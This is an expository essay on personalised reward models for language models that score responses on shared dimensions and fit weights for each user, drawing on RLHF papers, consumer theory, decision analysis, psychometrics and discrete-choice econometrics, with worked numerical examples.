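# Shared Features and Personal Weights in Models of Human Preference

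## What does it mean to share the features and personalise only the weights?

A personalised preference model uses statistics to predict which of two answers a particular person would choose. Some of these models score every answer on the same dimensions for everyone and learn only how much each dimension matters to each person. Researchers have recently adapted this idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's opinions, which often differ.

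### From choices to a reward

Developers mostly gather these opinions by pairwise comparison, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the one they like better. Nobody has to define a good answer or score it, which helps with qualities that are hard to define, such as helpfulness. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress first and then suggests a single practice run. Both are sensible, and two people might choose differently.

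A reward model summarises many such choices as a function r(x,y), which assigns a single number to a response y to a prompt x. The number is meant to be higher the more people prefer the response. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and replacing the layer that produces words with a small one that produces a single number.

Developers then use that number in training. In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first teach a language model to answer questions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. RLHF is now only one part of what happens to a model after its initial training on text. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and describes it as the part that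 deals largely with style and preferences that are hard to quantify. One would expect people to differ on these matters.

Getting from rewards to choices takes an assumption, and nearly everyone in this field makes the same one. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, supposes that each item has a positive strength p and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

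P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, because only the difference between rewards matters.

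To fit the model, a computer adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A choice to which the model gave a 95% probability adds about 0.05 to the loss, and one to which it gave 5% adds about 3, so confident mistakes have the most influence on how r is adjusted.

### What one reward for everyone loses

The usual practice is to pool all the comparisons and fit one reward. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) illustrates the problem with this approach using a subjective question to which 51% of the audience prefer the first answer and 49% the second. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of them unhappy every time, or it can give each answer as often as people prefer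 it, which leaves everybody unhappy about half the time.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a single reward model fitted to these choices would learn a difference of about 0.04 between the rewards for the two answers, since σ(0.04) is 0.51. It would learn the same difference from a population in which everyone was close to indifferent, so the fitted reward doesn't show that this population is split into two camps with firm views.

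Barreto and colleagues measure the loss with a game in which a player picks one of the two answers and scores a point if a randomly chosen user prefers it. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers the first answer. A player who must pick before seeing the user can expect at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E denotes the average over users. A player who sees the user first can expect E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never lower. In the 51/49 case, the two scores are 0.51 and 1 if users always pick their favourite, and about 0.51 and 0.8 if they pick it only 80% of the time.

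The game somewhat overstates the benefit of personalisation, because the player who sees the user also knows what that user likes, whereas a real system has to learn it. The theoretical analysis in the same paper accounts for this need to learn. When everyone agrees, a model that distinguishes between users gains nothing and may need more examples to reach the same error. The case for personal rewards therefore depends on how much people disagree and how easily a system can learn what each of them wants.

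### Three designs

Personalising a reward model requires one extra column in the data, an anonymous label for the person who made each choice. Designs differ in how they use this label.

| Design | Reward for user u | Fitted on everyone's choices | Fitted on one user's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for all | r(x,y) | the whole model | nothing |
| One reward per user | r_u(x,y) | nothing | the whole model |
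| Shared dimensions, personal weights | w_u · φ(x,y) | φ | w_u |

A separate model for each user can represent any taste, but it is usually impractical. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model typically needs thousands of data points, which few users will supply, and that training and maintaining all those models costs money.

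The third design splits the reward in two:

r_u(x,y) = w_u · φ(x,y).

φ(x,y) is a list of scores, one for each dimension, and w_u is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results. Because φ doesn't depend on u, a response gets the same scores whoever reads it, and because w_u doesn't depend on x or y, a person's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Keeping the weights fixed is less restrictive than it looks, because φ can be as complicated as the developer likes and can score the same sentence differently after different prompts, as long as it does so in the same way for everyone.

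Sharing the features greatly reduces how many numbers a model has to learn. The simplest model in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed summary of each prompt and response, which is 4,096 numbers long in the paper's experiments. A separate linear reward for each user would need 4,096 numbers per user, or about 4.1 million for a thousand users. With eight shared dimensions, a thousand users need about 33,000 shared numbers plus eight each, or roughly 41,000 in all.

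Both of the other designs are extreme cases of this one. If all users have the same weights, the model is a single reward for everybody. If there are as many dimensions as users, each user can have a private one, and nothing forces the model to find anything users have in common. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many dimensions and too flexible a φ, the model may in effect become a set of independent reward models, from which a developer can learn little about a new user.

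### Ana and Ben

Suppose φ has three dimensions: accuracy, brevity and warmth. Response A scores (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and response B scores (0.7, 0.9, 0.4). A is somewhat more accurate and slightly warmer, and B is much shorter. Ana's weights are (4, 0.5, 1) and Ben's are (2, 2, 1).

| Dimension | A minus B | Ana's weight | Contribution for Ana | Ben's weight | Contribution for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
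| Accuracy | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Brevity | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.35 | 2 | −1.40 |
| Warmth | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Reward difference | | | 0.55 | | −0.90 |

Ana's full reward is 4.2 for A and 3.65 for B, and Ben's is 2.7 for A and 3.6 for B. The logistic function turns each person's difference in reward into a probability of choosing A, which is about 0.63 for Ana and 0.29 for Ben.

Ana and Ben agree on every fact about the two responses, including that A is more accurate and B is shorter. They also both value accuracy, brevity and warmth, but they disagree about how much each matters relative to the others. If Ben insisted that A was the shorter response, or if he and Ana meant different things by "warm", the formula could not represent that difference.

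People with different weights can also make the same choice. A response C with scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) would be as accurate as A and nearly as short as B. It would lead B by 0.75 for Ana and by 0.2 for Ben, so both would be more likely to choose C, with probabilities of 0.68 and 0.55. The weights matter most when a gain on one dimension means a loss on another.

The overall size of the weights also matters. Doubling all of Ana's weights would leave A as her favourite but raise the probability that she chooses it from 0.63 to 0.75. Larger weights describe someone whose choices follow the scores more closely and look less noisy.

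A single reward fitted to equal numbers of Anas and Bens would see A chosen 46% of the time and would lean slightly towards B, which suits Ben and not Ana. (Averaging their weights also favours B, by a slightly different margin.)

### Named dimensions and fitted ones

A written schema is a list of named properties, such as accuracy, brevity and warmth, with a rule for scoring each one. Earlier work on language models relied on written schemas. Shenfeld and colleagues recount that researchers trained separate reward functions for properties such as helpfulness, harmlessness and factuality, then optimised a weighted sum of them. Someone had to choose the properties in advance, and the user's weights usually came from an explicit statement.

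A learned basis drops both requirements. The computer fits the dimensions to many users' choices, producing unnamed columns of numbers. This helps because people often cannot say why they prefer one answer to another, or put a figure on how much they value concision, but they can still choose. The drawback is that nobody knows at the start what each dimension represents. The formula is the same for both kinds of features, and a model can combine them. Barreto and colleagues note that a developer could add handcrafted scores for safety or factuality to a learned list.

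Bose and colleagues trace the learned version to collaborative ranking, a method from recommender systems. The method starts with a large, mostly empty table that has a row for each user and a column for each item, and fills the gaps by assuming that a few underlying patterns generate the whole table. The number of patterns is the rank. A shop's catalogue has a column for each product, but the "items" here are all possible prompts with all possible responses, which are far too many to list. The function φ solves that problem by computing the scores of any text, including text that nobody has rated.

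### Training and adaptation

Fitting such a model to people happens in two stages, which Barreto and colleagues call training and adaptation. Training fits φ together with the weights of the seen users, the people whose choices are in the dataset. If a written schema comes with its own scoring rule, φ already exists and little is left to fit at this stage. Adaptation fits the weights of a new person, an unseen user, while φ stays fixed.

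Adaptation is the easy stage. For each pair that the new user has judged, it subtracts one response's scores from the other's, then finds the weights that make the user's choices most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a second-best answer. Training a learned basis offers no such guarantee, because it must find φ and the weights at the same time, and the two are multiplied together.

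Suppose we know only that Ana chose A over B. A's score minus B's was 0.2 for accuracy, −0.7 for brevity and 0.1 for warmth, so her choice suggests that 0.2 times her accuracy weight plus 0.1 times her warmth weight exceeds 0.7 times her brevity weight. Her true weights satisfy this inequality (0.9 > 0.35), but so do the weights of someone who cares only about accuracy or only about warmth. Each further comparison rules out more candidate weights, provided it involves a new trade-off between the dimensions. Shenfeld and colleagues also penalise large weights at this stage, which is useful because a few perfectly consistent choices would otherwise push the fitted weights towards infinity.

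Some personalised reward models instead compress a user's past choices into a code and feed it to a neural network along with the response. Others represent each user as an ideal point in a space of responses and rank responses by their distance from it. The linear split is less flexible than these models, but it is simple to adapt to each user.

### Three versions in two months

Three groups published almost the same architecture in March and April 2025. Barreto and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model and focus on how its errors depend on the number of people and examples in the data. Shenfeld and colleagues, at MIT and Boston University, call theirs PReF, for Personalization via Reward Factorization, and work mainly on stable training and on choosing the questions that reveal most about a new user. Bose and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Washington, call theirs LoRe,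 for low-rank reward modelling. They stress the link with collaborative ranking and test the model on several preference datasets.

The formulas differ only in which weights they allow. LoRe uses simplex weights, which are never negative and sum to one, while the other two allow signed weights. A negative weight on brevity can then represent someone who likes long answers, whereas LoRe needs a separate dimension that rewards length.

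Later work keeps this split but changes how the weights are found. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a common starting point from which a new user's weights need only a small adjustment. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a network to estimate the weights from a few of the user's choices, without fitting them.

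*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into population weights, which all users share, and a personal deviation: w_u = w̄ + δ_u. If Ana and Ben were the whole population and the population weights were their average, those weights would be (3, 1.25, 1), Ana's deviation would be (1, −0.75, 0), and Ben's would be (−1, 0.75, 0). Setting every deviation to zero gives everyone the same reward, so a researcher can compare the model with and without its personal part. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same split for image generation and adds a penalty on the deviations, which keeps the weights of a user who has made only a few choices close to the population weights.

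## Why would people share the dimensions of quality and differ only in how much each counts?

The formula w_u · φ(x,y) reduces the amount of data needed, whether or not it describes people well. The claim that it does describe them well needs a defence, and papers on personalised reward models usually give a brief one. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that users' preferences have a low-dimensional structure, cite a 2011 paper by Rentfrow and colleagues in support, and describe each weight as the importance a user assigns to a base reward function. In doing so, they treat several claims as one, though each can be true or false separately.

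### Three claims in one formula

One claim is that people's preferences vary along only a few directions, so a few numbers about a person are enough to predict their choices. A second is that these directions are aspects people could name, such as accuracy or warmth. A third is that people agree on what counts as more of an aspect and whether more is better, and differ only in how important the aspect is to them.

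Preferences can vary along few directions even when people disagree about what is good. Suppose Carla's ideal answer is 100 words long and Dan's is 300, and each likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal. Let L be an answer's length and a be a person's ideal length, both in hundreds of words, and let the reward be −(L − a)², which equals 2aL − L² − a². For each person, a² is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect comparisons between answers. Two shared dimensions, L and L², can therefore represent any ideal length. Carla's weights on them are (2, −1) and Dan's are (6, −1). Dan's weight on L is three times Carla's because he prefers longer answers, even though he cares about length no more than she does.

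The number of dimensions a researcher finds depends partly on which weights the model allows. A model that allows negative weights can represent two groups with exactly opposite tastes on one dimension, but a model with simplex weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one, needs two.

People could also agree on how good something is in each of two hundred aspects but weigh every aspect differently. They would then disagree only about importance, but no short list of numbers would describe any one person's preferences.

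Good predictions can't show that the dimensions match aspects of quality that people would name, either. Ana, from the earlier example, gives brevity a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 1. If we replace those two dimensions with their sum and their difference, her weights become 0.75 and −0.25 and every predicted choice stays the same, although few people would call "brevity minus warmth" an aspect of quality. More generally, Shenfeld and colleagues note that any invertible mixing of the dimensions leaves the rewards unchanged if the weights are adjusted to undo it.

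### Why the number of dimensions needs a limit

Bose and colleagues write the user-by-item table of collaborative ranking as P = WR, where R holds the items' scores on B dimensions and W holds the users' weights. They also assume that B is much smaller than the number of users or items, and the claim that people share dimensions and differ only in their weights depends on this assumption. If B may equal the number of users, a researcher can set R = P and give each user a weight of 1 on their own row and 0 on every other. The equation then holds exactly for any table, including one filled with random numbers. The weights are also non-negative and sum to 1 for each user, as LoRe requires.

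A model that uses each of a thousand users' rewards as a separate feature can fit all of them perfectly, whether or not they share any tastes. That fit helps little with a new user, whose reward may not be a mixture of the existing thousand. Even if it is, estimating a thousand weights requires observing many of the new user's choices.

A model with only a few dimensions, fixed in advance, rules out many more patterns of choices. Suppose φ has eight dimensions and a new user judges eight pairs of responses, none of them redundant. Some set of signed weights will reproduce whatever the user chooses, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the user shares those dimensions. With twenty pairs, a standard counting formula for linear classifiers shows that the weights can reproduce at most 18% of the possible patterns of choices. With fifty pairs, the share falls to about one in 5.5 million.

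Real choices are noisy, so we shouldn't expect a model to fit fifty of them perfectly. A better test is whether a few dimensions, fitted to some people's choices and then frozen, predict other people's choices on pairs that weren't used to fit those people's weights.

### Goods as bundles of characteristics

Economists had a reason to expect shared dimensions long before reward models existed. *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster, 1976), a reprint of a 1966 article, assumes that goods have characteristics in fixed proportions and that people have preferences about those characteristics, not the goods themselves. A loaf of bread contains the same fibre and salt whoever buys it, but buyers differ in what they want from it. Wierenga (1984) points out in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model* that this view connects directly with the multi-attribute models that consumer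 researchers had developed.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, call it a primitive postulate of consumer theory that "the description of a resource allocation does not depend on consumer characteristics". Tastes and perceptions affect only how the consumer evaluates the allocation. In a reward model, φ is the shared description and w_u is the individual evaluation.

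Lancaster's assumption that a good has the same characteristics for everyone is easier to accept for bread than for prose. A laboratory can measure the salt in bread, and a computer can count the words in a reply, but the reply's warmth may depend on who is reading it. The assumption also does not specify how people combine the characteristics, whereas the reward formula requires a weighted sum.

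### When preferences add up

Decision analysts worked out when a person's preferences can be represented by adding up scores on separate attributes. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) cover this at book length in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, and Keeney (1975) gives a short version in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*. The central condition is preferential independence. Accuracy and brevity are preferentially independent of warmth if the amount of accuracy a person would give up for more brevity doesn't depend on how warm the reply is. According to the abstract of *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence*, if every subset of the attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, an additive function can represent the person's ranking of the options.

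Ten attributes have 1,022 subsets, excluding the empty set and the full one, but not all of them need to be checked. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) describes a result by Gorman that reduces the number of checks. When two overlapping groups of attributes each pass the test, so do their union, their intersection and the part of each group outside the overlap. Checking a chain of nine overlapping pairs is therefore enough to cover all ten attributes.

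A stronger condition, utility independence, concerns gambles: a person's preferences among lotteries over one attribute must not depend on the levels of the others. Keeney's 1975 survey states that with three or more attributes, if one of them is utility independent of the rest and forms a preferentially independent pair with each of the others, the person's utility must take one of two forms:

u = Σ k_i u_i(x_i), or 1 + k·u = Π (1 + k·k_i·u_i(x_i)).

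Each u_i is a curve from 0 to 1 that gives the value of different levels of attribute i, and k_i is that attribute's scaling constant. The additive form applies when the constants sum to one, and the multiplicative form applies otherwise.

A similar theorem covers two attributes. Suppose they are accuracy and relevance, each with a constant of 0.2. The constants sum to 0.4, so the form is multiplicative, and k is 15. An accurate answer to the wrong question and a wrong answer to the right question are each worth 0.2, while an answer that is both accurate and relevant is worth 1. Taking logarithms would turn the product back into a sum and keep the ranking, but it would change the size of the differences, which the Bradley–Terry model also uses.

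The reward formula requires additivity within each person and the same curves for everyone. In Keeney's procedure, each decision maker provides a full set of curves as well as the constants. The shared-feature model lets only the constants vary between people. Carla and Dan have different curves for length, so the model could represent both only by adding L² as a second dimension.

Keeney describes an early test by Yntema and Klem with twenty US Air Force pilots. They built a utility function for each pilot over three attributes of a landing: cloud ceiling, visibility and fuel left at touchdown. They then showed each pilot forty pairs of situations, compared his choices with those his function implied, and judged the results satisfactory. Each function had three curves and eight scaling constants, which made it more flexible than a weighted sum. The study is therefore better evidence for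 a shared list of attributes than for adding them up, although the researchers chose the list themselves.

Independence can fail in ordinary cases. *CP-nets* (2011), a paper on representing conditional preferences, gives the example of a diner who prefers red wine with vegetable soup and white wine with fish soup. Adding a score for the wine to a score for the soup cannot reproduce these preferences. The soup's score is the same whichever wine the diner chooses, so if red scores higher than white with vegetable soup, it must also score higher with fish soup.

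The remedy is to add a dimension that scores whether the wine suits the soup. A reward model can do the same for a user who likes jokes in casual replies but hates them in formal ones. But ten aspects form 45 pairs, and a model that needs a dimension for many of those pairs no longer has a short list. Keeney suggests that assuming independence may be a good approximation even where it doesn't strictly hold.

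### Evidence from perception and values

Psychologists built a statistical model with shared dimensions and personal weights in order to study perception. In individual differences scaling, subjects judge how similar pairs of things are, and the method places the things in a common space whose axes each subject stretches or shrinks. For subject s, the distance between items i and j is

d_s(i,j) = √( Σ_t w_st (x_it − x_jt)² ),

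where x_it is the position of item i on dimension t and w_st is the subject's weight on that dimension. Suppose that country A differs from B by 3 units of wealth and from C by 2 units of political alignment. A subject with weights of (1, 1) sees distances of 3 and 2, and finds A more like C. A subject with weights of (0.25, 4) sees distances of 1.5 and 4, and finds A more like B. Both have the same map of the three countries.

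Horan proposed this model in 1969. According to the Psychometric Society, the model became widely known as INDSCAL after Carroll and Chang (1970) introduced a method for estimating all its parameters. Slides from the Psychometric Society (2016) report Carroll's answer to the question of credit, which was that Horan had not solved for the individual weights or the rotation of the common space. Rotating the axes leaves ordinary distances unchanged, so any set of axes fits equally well. But when subjects stretch the axes by different amounts, rotation changes the distances, and one set of axes can fit the data better than the others. The weighted sum in a reward model lacks this advantage, so brevity and warmth could be replaced by their sum and difference without changing any prediction.

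Individual differences scaling shows that researchers can apply the idea to real judgements. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because a subject who pays close attention to wealth when comparing countries may not care whether a country is rich. Later psychometricians compared the weighted model with more complex transformations of the common space, since weights don't capture every way people can differ.

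Research on values is more closely related to preference. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, distinguishes ten types of values by the goals they express, including security, achievement and benevolence. Schwartz (2022) holds that a value influences action when it is relevant in the context and important to the person, and that action reflects a trade-off among competing values. This resembles the reward formula, with relevance corresponding to a difference in scores between two options and importance to a weight.

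*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) brings together surveys from 63 nations. People in almost all of them recognised the ten value types. Respondents rated 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their own lives, and separate analyses within 47 cultures indicated that 45 of these values had nearly the same meaning everywhere. Researchers in 18 countries also added values they thought were missing from the survey, but these correlated with the existing types and revealed no new one.

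Individuals ranked the values quite differently, but average rankings were similar across nations. Benevolence came first in representative or near-representative samples from 13 nations, and in samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54. Power came last or close to it. In about 83% of the samples, the average ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the overall one. In reward-model terms, this suggests large population weights that most societies share. The averages are less informative about personal deviations, because averaging over a few hundred people removes most of them.

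Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that self-reports may be lip service, but reply that the same questionnaires relate as expected to behaviour such as voting, consumer purchases and the choice of a medical specialty. They add that in Finland and Israel, people's tendency to present themselves favourably did not explain the ratings. This reasonably addresses the doubt about honesty, but the design raises others. Respondents rated a list that researchers gave them, so the shared dimensions came partly from the design. The scale ran from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), leaving only one point for negative weights. Schwartz and Bardi chose it because people in pretests mostly saw values as desirable.

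The larger difficulty is that values are goals, while a reward model scores texts. Two people may both care about benevolence but disagree about whether a frank reply or a gentle one is more benevolent. Schwartz's findings support the claim that people recognise the same broad goals and rank them differently, but they don't show whether people would agree on how well a given reply serves each goal.

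### What random weights can approximate

A theorem from econometrics seems at first to settle the matter. McFadden and Train study the mixed logit model, in which everyone sees the same features and each person's weights come from a distribution G over the population. The share of people who choose option i from a set C is

P(i) = ∫ [ e^(w·φ_i) / Σ_{j∈C} e^(w·φ_j) ] dG(w).

With two options, the expression in square brackets is the Bradley–Terry probability for a person with weights w, so the full formula is the shared-feature model averaged over users.

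McFadden and Train prove that a model with shared features and personal weights can approximate the choices of almost any population of people who maximise some utility. For any tolerance, there is a finite list of features and a distribution of weights that together match every choice probability to within that tolerance. The main conditions are that utility is bounded and continuous, that the measured attributes lie in a bounded range, and that ties have zero probability.

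The proof approximates the true utility by a polynomial in the option's attributes and the person's unobserved tastes. Each term is a product of a part that depends on the option, which becomes a feature, and a part that depends on the person, which becomes a weight. Carla and Dan's rewards already have this form, since 2aL is a personal number times L. The last step adds a little random noise of the kind that produces logit probabilities.

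This argument does not guarantee that k is small. A polynomial of degree three in ten attributes has 285 terms besides the constant, and one of degree five has 3,002. Under the theorem, the analyst can also choose the features after learning what the population is like and how much error is tolerable, whereas a developer with eight dimensions has to fix them before knowing whether they suit the next user. McFadden and Train acknowledge that the theorem gives no practical guidance on how many terms an acceptable approximation needs. They add that, in simulations, fairly simple models with few underlying factors captured quite complex differences in taste. This is encouraging, but it depends on the tastes that the simulations assumed.

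More recently, Lu and Saito considered models in which utility is a continuous function of a product's characteristics, without random noise. They proved that mixed logit can approximate such a model only if both belong to the same parametric family. A mixed logit model whose fixed list of features includes length (L) but not L² therefore cannot approximate a population whose members have different ideal lengths.

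*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) examines when random weights can approximate every possible mix of rankings over a fixed, finite set of options. In general, this requires the number of features to be at least the number of options minus one. By that count, eight dimensions are enough for nine responses to a prompt, but twenty responses would need nineteen.

If people share the dimensions and differ only in the weights, geometry limits how they can rank responses. With four responses scored on two dimensions, each of the six pairs changes order twice as the direction of the weights turns through a full circle, so at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. If the weights can't be negative, they cover only a quarter of the circle, and at most seven rankings remain.

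The same paper applies the result to sales data for four DVDs with two characteristics and finds that the standard model cannot approximate half of the rankings well. In a constructed example, a retailer uses such a model to decide which product to drop. The model predicts that buyers of one product would switch to others, but a quarter of the customers leave instead.

These results set a demanding standard because they cover every logically possible ranking, including many that perhaps nobody holds. Eight dimensions might still work well for real users if few of them hold the excluded rankings, which can only be determined from their choices.

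## Where do the shared dimensions come from?

Whether eight dimensions are enough for real users depends on which eight they are. A developer can write them down before seeing anyone's choices or fit them to the choices of many people, and the two methods fail in different ways.

### From a ready-made list to a discovered one

Most systems from 2023 and 2024 used an existing list of properties. Bose and colleagues explain that in some of these systems, developers trained one language model for each property and then combined the models according to weights that someone supplied. UltraFeedback, a public dataset that Barreto and colleagues use in their experiments, includes GPT-4's scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness.

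Compositional preference models, which Go and colleagues introduced in 2024, removed the need to train a reward function for each property. The researchers wrote a prompt for each one, had a language model reply with a score, and used logistic regression to find the weights that best explained recorded choices. Somebody still had to write the list. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, gave that job to a language model as well. (Three of them had also worked on the compositional model.)

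In FaST, every user answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions by picking one of several responses to each. Thonet and colleagues built two datasets to test the method. ELIP has 100 open-ended questions, such as "What is civil engineering?", with four responses each. DnD has 129 situations from a fantasy role-playing game, with three possible actions each. The researchers use about half of each dataset as the questionnaire (50 questions from ELIP and 64 situations from DnD) and the rest to check the predictions.

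To find the dimensions, the researchers put the whole questionnaire into a single prompt and asked GPT-4o for 20 features that describe how the responses differ. The prompt contained the questions and responses but not the users' choices, so the list is the same for all users. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote a name, a question to ask about a response, and a description of both ends of the scale. The ELIP list includes humorous tone, technical jargon, visual imagery and practicality.

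A much smaller language model then scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature, using a separate prompt each time. Go and colleagues had taken the score from the text the model wrote. Thonet and colleagues instead average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the model gives a probability of 0.40 to a score of 3, 0.55 to 4 and 0.05 to 5, the response receives 3.65, whereas keeping only the most likely score would give it a 4.

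Only the user's weights remain to be fitted. Since the user picks from several responses, FaST replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with the logit formula for several options, which also appears inside the mixed logit model. The problem is still convex, as it is with two options. Fitting the weights of all eight ELIP users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning a conventional reward model on the same data took about 50 minutes on a graphics processor. The seven seconds exclude scoring the responses, which also needs a graphics processor but happens only once for all users.

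Thonet and colleagues tested several versions of the method on questions they had not used for fitting. The table shows how often each version picked the right response out of four on ELIP, with two models as scorers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Version | Llama 3.2 3B as scorer | Phi-4-Mini as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| FaST with 20 features | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Same, keeping only the likeliest score | 62.0% | 72.9% |
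| 40 features | 72.4% | 75.3% |
| Another list of 20 features | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| Compositional preference model with the 20 features | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| Average scores of the chosen responses as weights | 25.8% | 38.9% |

Scoring matters more here than the number of features. Doubling the number of features adds at most 1.4 percentage points, while replacing Llama with Phi adds 4.3 and averaging over the possible scores adds between 2.4 and 9. The averaging also accounts for nearly all of FaST's lead over the compositional model.

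The last row shows why the weights need fitting. The average scores of a user's chosen responses partly reflect what all the responses have in common. If every response in the questionnaire is precise, averaging gives precision a large weight even for a user who pays no attention to it. Fitting avoids this by comparing each chosen response with the ones the user did not choose.

These accuracies are for simulated users. GPT-4o wrote the responses, listed the features and made the choices, so the features probably fit these choices better than they would fit people's. Each of the eight ELIP users has a different combination of three two-way preferences from a 2023 dataset called *Personalized Soups*: child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal.

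Even so, none of the 20 features measures length, although half the simulated users want concise answers and half want detailed ones. The closest is precision, which GPT-4o defined as how precise and detailed the explanation is. The list does include biological focus, mechanical focus and evolutionary perspective, which seem to describe the topics of the questions more than users' preferences.

### Weighting the criteria of a rubric

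Written schemas have recently become common as rubrics. A rubric lists the criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. Experts or language models write the criteria. A language model then checks a response against each one, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Developers use the scores to compare models or to reward them during training.

Many of these systems give every criterion the same weight. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), equal weighting lets an incorrect answer about the capital of France beat a correct one by including a heading and a friendly closing line. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because a response that meets three versions of the same criterion gets credit three times.

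Some developers ask a language model to assign all the weights at once. Yang and colleagues doubt that language models do this reliably, and instead have one compare the criteria two at a time. For each pair, the model judges which criterion matters more for the prompt. It sees the pair in both orders, and the judgement counts only if the two answers agree. The researchers record a win as a fixed ratio α, a loss as 1/α and a tie as 1, and arrange these numbers in a table A with a row and a column for each criterion. The weights w are the solution of

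A w = λ w

with the largest λ, scaled to sum to one. If the comparisons are consistent, a criterion that beats another receives exactly α times its weight. The largest λ then equals the number of criteria, and a higher value is a sign of contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. When the contradictions exceed a threshold, the model sees its earlier judgements and compares all the pairs again.

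Suppose the French rubric has three criteria: a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness is judged more important than each of the other two, which tie, and α is 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A correct answer without a heading or friendly closing then scores 0.6, and an incorrect answer with both scores 0.4. Equal weights would give them 0.33 and 0.67. If α were 2, the two answers would tie at 0.5. The choice of α therefore matters, but it can't be determined from the comparisons, because they record only which criterion is more important.

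Yang and colleagues report that, on six benchmarks, their weights agreed with recorded preferences more often than equal weights and several competing methods did. These weights change from prompt to prompt but are the same for every user, which is the reverse of w_u. The criteria couldn't simply be reused in a personalised model either, because a user's weight on "names Paris as the capital" would be useless for the next prompt. This is why Thonet and colleagues ask GPT-4o for features that apply to the whole questionnaire.

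### Fitting the dimensions to choices

A basis can be learned from choices labelled with the user who made them, without a list of dimensions. The computer starts with rough values for φ and for everyone's weights. For each choice, it calculates the probability that the current model gives to the user's pick, then adjusts φ and that user's weights to raise that probability. Ana's choices change her own weights and the φ that everyone shares. Over many choices, φ therefore moves towards distinctions that help predict what many people choose. The user labels are essential. Barreto and colleagues found that features learned without them adapted to new users hardly better than a single reward for all.

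Barreto and colleagues make the smallest change to an ordinary reward model. They replace the final layer of Gemma, a two-billion-parameter language model, with d outputs, one for each dimension. A separate table holds d weights for each user. Training adjusts the table and the language model together, so the model can learn to detect properties of a text that its earlier training did not emphasize. Their main experiments used 6,000 training steps with 32 comparisons each, or about three passes through UltraFeedback.

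The simplest version of LoRe leaves the language model alone. Bose and colleagues start from an existing reward model and remove its last step, which turns a long list of numbers summarising the prompt and response into a single reward. This list is the embedding, e(x,y). A matrix A with one row per dimension turns it into the shared scores:

φ(x,y) = A e(x,y).

Training fits only A and the users' weights. This takes little compute, but φ cannot contain any distinction that the embedding has lost. Bose and colleagues also describe two more flexible versions. One replaces A with a small neural network, and the other makes limited adjustments to the language model.

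Because LoRe uses simplex weights, each user's reward is a weighted average of the shared rewards, and a user's weights cannot all increase at once. LoRe can therefore distinguish Ana from someone with the same priorities but more consistent choices only if the shared rewards include both stronger and weaker versions of the same taste.

### Why joint training is harder than it looks

Fitting φ and the weights together is difficult because the model multiplies them, which makes the loss non-convex. Take one user, one dimension and one pair of responses, and let f be the difference between the two responses' scores on that dimension and w the user's weight. The loss is −log σ(wf), which is 0.31 when w and f are both 1 and also when both are −1. Halfway between these two points, w and f are both zero and the loss is 0.69. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

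The two solutions are equally good, since one only reverses the meaning of the dimension. Between them is a point where w and f are both zero. A small change to either one alone leaves the product at zero, so an optimiser that follows the slope gets stuck there. With thousands of users and a neural network for φ, there are many more places to get stuck. Shenfeld and colleagues report that the result depends heavily on the starting values and that training sometimes produces user weights that carry no useful information. LoRe's linear map doesn't avoid the problem, because the model still multiplies A by the weights.

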